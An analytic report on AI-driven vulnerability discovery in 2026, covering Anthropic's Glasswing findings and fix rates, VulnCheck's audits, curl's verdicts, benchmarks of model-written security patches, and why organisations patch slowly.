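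Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's scans of open-source software had produced fewer than a third as many candidates, so most of the verified flaws must have come from partners.

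None of these totals includes a count of fixes. Partners have probably fixed a larger share than open-source projects have, because a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox bugs in a single release, and one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But companies chose to publicise these successes, and the share of issues Anthropic fixed is unclear without the number it found. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

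### From candidate to fix

An open-source finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, reassesses its severity and, if it is real, writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask to receive findings without this review. Anthropic counts a finding as patched once it knows that the maintainers have released a fix, even if users have not installed it.

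The May counts below come mostly from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November counts from the dashboard itself, published by Anthropic (2026):

| Stage (all severities) | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
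| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%, while the share that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. On 30 November, EconoTimes was still reporting the same totals from Anthropic of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, with 629 patched.

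The table mixes trivial bugs with serious ones. In its May update, Anthropic gave separate figures for the 6,202 candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. From this, Anthropic estimated that the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. The estimate holds only if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones, and it may be too high if reviewers started with the most convincing candidates.

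By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious bugs, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them (14%). Another 827 confirmed serious bugs had not yet been reported. Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because the usual 90-day window for repairs had not yet passed, and partly because it had missed fixes that maintainers released without an advisory. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

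Timing can't fully explain the lack of known fixes. The 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were all more than 90 days old by late August. Even if all 629 fixes known in November were for those reports, about 60% of them would still lack a known fix. This figure is rough because some of the reports may have been duplicates or described bugs that maintainers decided not to fix.

Anthropic also said in May that serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can't include bugs that maintainers hadn't yet patched.

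### VulnCheck's audits

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has audited Anthropic's record several times. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, calls the result "a staggering failure". It counts 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn by Anthropic. It also counts nearly 12,000 new findings since September, but only 15 new fixes.

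VulnCheck took the number of fixes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings. Each entry starts out as little more than a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

The ledger and the dashboard count fixes differently. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared them and found 217 entries marked "fixed" in the ledger and 629 fixes on the dashboard. The ledger may mark a finding as fixed only once its details are public, which can be weeks after the patch. It hides the project's name until then, but VulnCheck's September audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), traced the 202 findings then marked as fixed to 113 projects.

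Between the two audits, the dashboard's count of fixes rose from 421 to 629. If that count is right, maintainers fixed about 200 findings in two months, not 15, and repairs have not "stalled". VulnCheck still has reason to complain about the record, because outsiders can't yet check most of those fixes.

The share fixed also depends on which total is used. The 629 fixes are 12% of the 5,087 reports, which is the better measure of how maintainers are coping, since they can't fix something that nobody has reported. To measure how much of the scanning has led to safer code so far, it is better to use all 37,966 candidates, of which 1.7% have led to fixes, though candidates are not confirmed flaws.

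In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates therefore don't support VulnCheck's reading that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. Findings that matched an issue someone else already knew about go under "withdrawn", together with retractions and entries whose details changed, so the ledger's totals don't show how common such matches are. Garrity's September audit contains better evidence that others were finding the same flaws, since maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed findings before Anthropic reported them.

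Anthropic's own duplicate reports still seem to have wasted maintainers' time. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the company said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The November dashboard lists only 3,225, because Anthropic had found that many reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them. The difference is close to the 1,668 duplicates added to the ledger since September, so maintainers probably received most of those duplicates.

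VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% true-positive rate, and this criticism is stronger. The rate counts duplicates as true positives, along with "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. It also covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have reviewed. Nearly two thirds of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through that review. The rate is good evidence that Claude seldom invents a bug, but it overstates how often a report is worth a maintainer's time.

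Anthropic and VulnCheck both have commercial interests in this debate. Finding many vulnerabilities promotes Anthropic's models, while VulnCheck sells help in deciding which ones matter. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck's November post ends with an advertisement. Cornelißen also has an interest, as the operator of a small AI bug-finding project that checks every finding before reporting it. That project has reported 120 findings, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

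### How serious were the findings?

In September, Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for the findings both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

The share of findings that Claude rated as serious is as high as nine tenths in Garrity's comparison because Anthropic sends the apparently serious ones for review and disclosure first. In May, Claude gave a high or critical rating to only 27% of candidates. Choosing findings by their high ratings also brings in many that Claude happened to overrate, so some ratings were likely to fall when someone else reviewed them.

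Still, a drop of 40 points is large, and it fits what the outside firms found. If Claude also rated as serious every finding that the maintainers did, the maintainers agreed with about 56% of Claude's serious ratings, and the firms agreed with 62%. A maintainer who treated each of Claude's "high" ratings as urgent would therefore rush to fix many bugs that could have waited.

### The shortage of reviewers

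Between 22 May and 2 November, the outside firms reviewed 4,476 candidates, or about 27 a day. Claude produced almost 15,000 new ones in that time, so the number awaiting review grew from about 21,000 to about 31,600. At the same pace, the firms would need more than three years to review them all, even if Anthropic stopped scanning.

Hiring more reviewers would speed up reporting, but the reports would pile up with the maintainers. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that the company agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before it sends one project a large number of findings, so some of the gap between findings and fixes is deliberate.

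Maintainers can't simply ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) explains that curl's team has no legal duty to fix flaws but would betray its users by leaving real ones in place. Some of the team also sell support for curl and have promised those customers secure releases. According to Cornelißen, curl has tried to cope with the volume since late October by accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which lets anyone help assess and fix them.

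Another way to reduce the load is for the finder to do more of the checking. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft, which both sell AI coding tools, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This approach needs the kind of skilled labour that Anthropic lacks. Money may help with some of the work. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for patching (TNW, 2026).

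### Reports that nobody has reviewed

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this because it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by then but had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects have to apply, and they can pause the reports or leave. They can also set which inputs the scanner treats as hostile and how it rates severity.

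Anthropic had penetration testers, who are paid to attack systems to find weaknesses, assess an early version. They examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 of these met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov especially valued reports with a working exploit.

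OSS Scanner moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That seems sensible, but it means the service offers little to the projects with the longest backlogs.

### curl's verdicts

curl joined in late October. On 5 November its maintainers received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Four days later, VulnCheck reported that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 it had published so far, had confirmed six as low severity and was still assessing nine. VulnCheck took this as another reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate.

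Stenberg published the results for all 45 on 18 November:

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch suggested in the last of these reports would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability the report warned about. At least one of the six early confirmations must also have been downgraded to an ordinary bug or less, which suggests that these judgements can be close.

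Whether this is a good result depends on whether the standard is real problems or vulnerabilities. The 91% share of real problems is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but curl counted only 11% of the findings as vulnerabilities, which is below the average for reports to curl in 2026. Stenberg notes that curl has recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a few months earlier.

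Nobody had reviewed the curl findings, so the curl figures can't show that outside firms were wrong about the findings they did review. The figures are also a poor guide to OSS Scanner's results elsewhere, because the penetration testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, while Anthropic's own analysis had rated almost everything in curl low. Curl has also been searched unusually thoroughly. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes an August post in which Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. AISLE then found six vulnerabilities within days. It isn't clear whether the 45 findings in November came from a better model or from a greater willingness to report minor problems.

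Even the ordinary bugs took work to fix. Stenberg thought the reports were too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often people had to work out the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved on 18 November.

### Shorter deadlines

On 16 November Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes the details. It will wait 30 days, down from 90, for serious flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027, and 45 days for all other flaws. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30.

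Anthropic argues that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw secret for three months no longer protects users. It says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries, but gives no figures. The argument is plausible, and the 18 findings that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic support it somewhat. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to work on fixes. Anthropic promises to include a patch or a workaround where it can, and to negotiate longer timelines for software that is hard to update. The new limits also won't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

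Some serious flaws have already gone unpatched past the old 90-day limit, which was three times as long as the new one (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Anthropic is giving their maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the reports. If any flaws still lack a patch then, attackers will be able to read about them before users can install a fix.

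## Can models write patches that work?

Models can usually write a patch that stops a known exploit, but on difficult flaws, many of those patches fix only part of the flaw or break something else, and ordinary tests often miss the problem. Companies report thousands of AI-assisted fixes but rarely publish enough to show how many were complete.

### What a good patch does

A good patch stops the exploit, removes the flaw behind it and keeps the program working. In an open-source project, it must also be acceptable to the maintainers.

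Suppose a website keeps its customers' invoices in one folder, with older ones in a subfolder named "2025". A customer's browser requests an invoice by name, such as "1042.pdf", and the site sends the file without checking the name. In a file path, "../" means "go up one folder", so an attacker who requests "../passwords.txt" gets a file from outside the invoice folder.

An agent patches the site to reject any file name that starts with "../". The patch passes the agent's two tests, since the attacker's original request now fails and "1042.pdf" still downloads. But the attacker can still get the same file by requesting "2025/../../passwords.txt", which goes down one folder and then up two.

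A stricter patch could reject any name with two dots in a row. That would block both attacks, but customers could no longer download an invoice named "Smith Ltd..pdf". The right fix works out where the requested file really is and sends it only if it is inside the invoice folder. The maintainers might still want the check in a shared function that protects other downloads too.

The usual automatic checks rerun the original exploit and the project's existing tests. A patch can pass these checks and still let attackers reach the flaw by another route, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026). Expert review is usually reliable, but it takes too much labour to keep up with today's backlogs.

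People also write bad patches, so a fair standard for models is somewhat below perfection. An earlier study cited in *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, found that about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% did not fully fix the flaw, and 5% introduced a new one.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in 54 million lines of code based on real open-source projects, and seven teams' systems searched the code. The organisers scored each patch against the exploits that all the teams had found, which is a tougher test than rerunning one exploit.

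DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). These figures correct the 77% and 61% that the organisers first announced, as CyberScoop reported, before they discovered that they had planted 63 flaws rather than 70. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although the page also describes it as a share of those identified. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found.

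These totals combine the results of all seven finalists, counting a flaw if any one of them found it, so they overstate what a single system achieved. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, did not work at all on the challenges from one Java project, and the second- and third-place systems stopped running partway through.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java code and none of the six in C. In *SoK*, a later analysis of the competition's records, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

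On average, teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes and spent about $152 per "competition task", which is not the same as the cost per fix. The $152 figure is also hard to reconcile with what the teams spent. According to Zhang and colleagues, Team Atlanta used about $103,000 of computing and model credits on 53 projects, or nearly $2,000 per project. Even if the other six teams had spent nothing, the average across all seven would have been about $280 per project. DARPA must have counted tasks or costs differently, so its figure is a poor basis for a budget.

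The teams' accuracy also varied widely. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 32% for the third-placed team, which submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges.

### When patches pass the tests but fail review

Three studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on who or what checks the patch. Zhang and colleagues asked experts to review patches for the competition's planted flaws. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) checked patches for 112 past bugs with the tests that each project's developers had written for their own fix. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined several automatic checks on patches for 213 flaws in C and C++ programs.

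| Study | Agent or model | Passed basic tests | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 52% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A simple patching agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 49% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 78% | 44% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 59% |

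In every row, at least 29% of all attempts passed the basic tests and then failed the stricter check. The rows can't be compared to measure progress from one study to the next, because the studies used different flaws and checks.

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent a working exploit for every flaw and three attempts. Claude Code, a general coding tool, produced patches that passed the automatic tests for 53 of the 63 flaws. Two reviewers then judged the patches for 20 of those 53 flaws to be wrong. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repeats but didn't fix the error that caused it. Another stopped a crash in an image program but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Running both agents cost about $340 in model fees, and checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks.

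*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports a similar result for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. An expert judged invalid more than 60% of the best agent's patches that passed the tests, so the agent had correctly fixed only 20% of the issues. These were compiler bugs, not security flaws, and the agent used GPT-5, which is now an old model.

Le and colleagues' stricter check is automatic, so other researchers can repeat it with little effort. They illustrate its value with a flaw in the programming language PHP, where a function that builds a list of numbers crashed when it received the wrong kind of input. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting every unusual combination of inputs, but the function is supposed to accept some of them, such as a number and a piece of text that contains a number. The developers' test checks one of these combinations, so that patch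 would fail it.

A developer's test may also reject a good patch that solves the problem differently, so the 61% could understate how many patches were acceptable. In Le and colleagues' figures, the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose by 17 points between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, while the share that stopped the exploit rose by 12.5 points. This contradicts their statement that scores on developers' tests are improving more slowly than scores on exploits. The share of exploit-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests fell from 44% to 33%, so newer models are getting better at more than suppressing crashes.

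### Patching where the program crashed

*PatchBench* is the most demanding of the three benchmarks, partly because Shen and colleagues made it harder for agents to reproduce fixes from memory. They had found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely matched the developers' published fixes. For *PatchBench*, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code.

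They also chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. Agents tend to edit the code where the program crashed, even when the error started elsewhere. In one example from the older benchmark, the compiler for a version of the Ruby language packed a function's inputs incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it read them. The agent added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the exploit, but a similar command still caused a crash, and some harmless commands could still produce wrong answers without showing an error.

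To catch patches that block only the original exploit, Shen and colleagues generated variants of each exploit and ran them against the patched program. Patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original exploit in 97% of tasks but stopped every variant in only 82%. The researchers also ran the project's own tests and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly patched copy. 59% of the patches passed all of these checks.

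Requiring the same output could have penalised working patches that produced different output, so the researchers inspected all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison. None had truly fixed the flaw. They also found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause in place, so the true success rate is probably closer to 55%.

Raising the computing budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score by only about two points, and 67 of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents. But the flaws in these tasks were unusually hard to trace, so agents should do better on a typical mix. Many flaws can be fixed just by adding a check at the place where the program crashes.

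Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password-manager company 1Password, were more pessimistic in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities, and few patches closed every known route of attack without causing unwanted changes. They argue that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws. Six flaws chosen for their complexity don't support so broad a conclusion, especially as some prompts deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. Their advice to have engineers who know the code supervise the work is easier to defend, and it fits the reviewers' findings in the DARPA study, where some wrong patches came from not knowing which of two reported packet lengths the program could trust.

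### Do people patch better with a model's help?

Most benchmarks test a model alone, but developers can correct its work. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 60 freelance developers will each fix some flaws with a chatbot and some without. The researchers will use hidden security tests to detect "fake fixes", which pass the visible functional tests but leave the program insecure.

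The researchers have so far run only a pilot with eight PhD students, who used GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model. The students averaged 13.8 minutes per task with the chatbot and 15.6 without it. They passed the security tests in 50% of the 16 AI-assisted attempts and 44% of the unassisted ones. Both fake fixes came from students working without the chatbot. The pilot is far too small to settle anything, but it shows why researchers need to test people's patches in the same way as models'.

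### Fixes that maintainers accepted

A maintainer's approval is a better sign of a patch's quality than a passed test, because the maintainer knows what the program should do and has to maintain the patched code. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from its CodeMender agent over six months, and that some of these projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. CodeMender checks its own patches and then sends them to people for review, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*.

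Nobody can calculate an acceptance rate without the number of patches that CodeMender proposed. Because humans reviewed the patches, the 72 fixes reflect the combined work of the agent and its reviewers. Some of the fixes may not have repaired a known vulnerability, since CodeMender also rewrites working code to prevent whole classes of flaws.

Google began offering CodeMender to customers as a managed service in July 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, reports that the agent checks whether a flaw is real by building and running exploits in sandboxes the customer controls. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes "incredible success" with CodeMender and Big Sleep on the company's own systems, including Chrome, but gives no counts.

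Outside researchers have also found evidence of AI-assisted fixes in public records. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined the code changes linked to security advisories that GitHub had reviewed. It found signs of a coding agent in 469 advisories, including 448 where an agent was credited in the code change itself. More than half of the 469 concerned flaws of high or critical severity, so developers are not using agents only for trivial repairs.

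The true number is probably higher, because developers don't always credit an agent. But a credit doesn't show which lines the agent wrote, and the researchers did not test whether the patches worked. They found no clear difference between how long GitHub took to review these advisories and others from the same months, but they did not measure how long the fixes took to write.

### Owners and volunteers

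The largest counts come from companies that repair their own code. Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, in public beta in the spring of 2026. Anthropic says customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks, about 100 a day. By comparison, the number of known fixes from Anthropic's reports to open-source projects rose by about three a day between late May and early November.

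Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, which is plausible, since a company's own engineers know the code and don't have to interpret a stranger's report. But other differences could also affect the two rates. Claude Security's customers may have far more code between them, and they can choose which findings to fix first. Anthropic did not say how many customers used the tool, how many flaws it found or how serious they were, so the count could include many easy fixes while dangerous flaws remain.

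The figure of more than 18,000 fixes inside Anthropic is even harder to interpret. EconoTimes reports it as a count of "security issues", which could be anything from serious software flaws to badly chosen settings. It doesn't give the time span or severity, or say whether a model found the issues or wrote the fixes. The figure is evidence of a large clean-up, but it doesn't measure how well Claude writes patches.

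Neither company's total shows how many patches failed and needed a second attempt, or how many broke something else. A buyer would learn more if independent engineers took a random sample of the fixes, tried new variants of each attack, and checked that the software still worked.

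## Do the fixes reach the systems at risk?

Fixes often reach the systems at risk weeks late, and some never arrive. Patching had already slowed before 2026, when AI helped double the number of published vulnerabilities. Models can do some of the installation work, but they can't make it convenient to restart a busy server or update a forgotten machine.

### How a patch can help attackers

Suppose thousands of companies run the flawed invoice website from the earlier example. The repaired version checks which folder a requested file is in before sending it. An attacker can compare the two versions, notice the new check and work out that the old version will send files from other folders. The attacker then looks for companies that still run the old version. Companies that installed the patch are safe from this attack, but the others are in more danger than before, because many more people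 now know about the flaw.

Comparing versions of commercial software used to take rare skills, because the vendor doesn't publish readable code. Schneier (2026) wrote in September that AI is good at deriving exploits from patches, so attackers would have exploits as soon as an update came out. According to Greig (2026, *Google*), Google's researchers are more cautious and think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare versions of a product than to look for new flaws.

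Holding patches back wouldn't solve the problem. According to the security vendor Miggo, Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, has said that bugs found with AI are hardly secret.

Slow patching was dangerous long before AI. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked up hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and computers that had it were immune.

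### From release to installation

An organisation first has to know which of its machines need the patch. On 6 March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, patched its systems within days but missed one application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax didn't notice until 30 July. Its patching policy relied on employees to know what software each application used. Years before, an audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching, but the company hadn't acted on it.

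Ordinary software can keep an inventory. A language model might help trace forgotten applications through old code and settings, but it would need access to both. In Hahn and colleagues' study, the tool for finding machines never got permission to query the company's systems on its own.

The next step is to decide which patches are most urgent. A model can read thousands of advisories and match them to the inventory, which could save a lot of time. It also needs data on which machines attackers can reach from the internet and what each one does. Agents may be able to collect some of this data. Aspen Digital, a policy group, says the UK's AI Security Institute used models to confirm misconfigurations in its own cloud systems at fairly low cost.

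Teams then test the patch, ideally on a copy of the system, to check that it doesn't break anything else. Models can write and run these tests. But in the studies of AI-written patches, ordinary tests missed many faults, so a team that relies on such tests could still break something important.

Finally, someone installs the patch, which often means restarting the machine during a maintenance period that managers have approved. Miggo points out that companies can't restart whole fleets of servers every week. Models help least with this step. Suppose a patch needs a week of decisions and testing, then waits three weeks for the next maintenance period. A model that halves the first week's work saves three or four days at most, and none if the maintenance date is fixed.

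### Twice as many vulnerabilities

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count that afternoon as 100,222. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

In a post on 9 November, VulnCheck had put the total at 93,450. New vulnerabilities can't easily explain a gap of almost 6,800 in four days. In August, a record month at the time, the total grew by about 350 a day, and at that rate the gap would take nearly three weeks to build up. VulnCheck didn't give a cut-off date, so the lower figure may already have been out of date when the post appeared. Or the two counts may follow different rules, but the total has roughly doubled by either count.

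The increase surprised forecasters. In the middle of the year, specialists at FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, were still predicting about 66,000 CVEs for 2026, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searches. VulnCheck could trace only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

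CVE totals are only a rough count of flaws. Jericho (2026) estimates in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* that at least 4,000 of the CVEs published in 2025 did not represent distinct vulnerabilities. Projects also assign CVEs differently. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the Linux project began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes in 2024. Mozilla, by contrast, put hundreds of Firefox bugs under three CVE numbers.

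Microsoft's monthly releases have grown even faster than the CVE total:

| Microsoft's monthly release | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| Average before June 2026 | About 100 |
| July | 570 or 622 |
| August | About 620 |
| September | 972 or 975 |
| October | 1,415 |

Hinton (2026) reports Cisco Talos's figures for the earlier average and for October in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. For July, Hendrix and Faler give 622, while Schneier and The CyberWire give 570, probably because they include different products or release dates.

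One Windows update can contain hundreds of fixes, so a release with 1,415 fixes creates much less extra work for a company's IT staff than the table suggests. But an update with more fixes changes more code, so there is more to test and more that could go wrong.

Most of these flaws also don't need an emergency response. Attackers were already using three of the flaws in September's release and one in October's. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have used in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Talos found that additions to this catalogue rose by 37% over a year, while published vulnerabilities rose by 105%. Still, a 37% increase in the most urgent work is a lot for a team that was already behind.

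The surge may not last. Talos expects it to level off once AI has worked through old code, and Torvalds saw signs in November that it had peaked. Miggo is more pessimistic, arguing that researchers still find bugs in Chrome and Linux after years of expert scrutiny.

### How long organisations take

The best-known figures on patching come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition gives a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that these data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so that surge can't have caused the slowdown. The number of published vulnerabilities has doubled since the start of 2026.

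*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion patching records that Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, supplied to Verizon. Each record covers one instance of a flaw, so a flaw found on 1,000 machines counts as 1,000 instances. In 2025, 35% of instances were still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% stayed unfixed much longer.

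Abbasi also reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because the two figures measure different things. If a company patches nine of its ten affected machines on day nine and the last on day 43, the median machine took nine days, but the company was vulnerable for 43. An attacker may need only that last machine, as at Equifax.

According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, said that telling people to patch faster no longer makes sense because the volume makes it impossible. Abbasi likewise argues that more staff and better tools can't close the gap, and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells.

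Abbasi's percentages imply that organisations closed about 216 million instances within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of 59%. The Qualys data therefore don't show a fixed limit on how much organisations can patch, but the total number of instances grew faster, by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Some of both increases may reflect Qualys monitoring more machines.

### The cost of hurrying

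Faster patching requires more people. Kobie (2026) reports in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* that the bank temporarily hired 1,000 outside contractors, in addition to 3,000 existing staff, to deal with flaws that Mythos and other models had found. The bank's chief executive said it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but that figure also includes work on money-laundering rules after a large fine, so the cost of the patching alone is unclear. Few organisations could afford anything similar, and if many tried, they would compete for the same contractors.

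Hurried updates can also break things, though the outages of November 2026 are weak evidence about patching in general. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages within about a week, which Hendrix and Faler took as a sign that the rush to patch was itself causing failures. The best evidence for that is the NSA's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to patching, the Associated Press reported. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

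How quickly a company should install an update depends on the flaw it fixes. Suppose installing the update without proper testing carries a 1 in 500 risk of a $1 million outage, an expected cost of $2,000. If waiting a month for tests carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $5 million breach, the expected cost of waiting is only $500, so the company should test first. If attackers are already using the flaw and the risk of that breach is 1 in 100, the expected cost of waiting is $50,000, and the company should install the update at once. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so organisations need simple rules for deciding when to test first.

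### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA issued such rules for US civilian agencies on 10 June 2026. Its directive, BOD 26-04, ranks each flaw by four factors, according to CISA (2026):

- whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue
- whether attackers can automate the exploit
- how much control a successful attacker would gain

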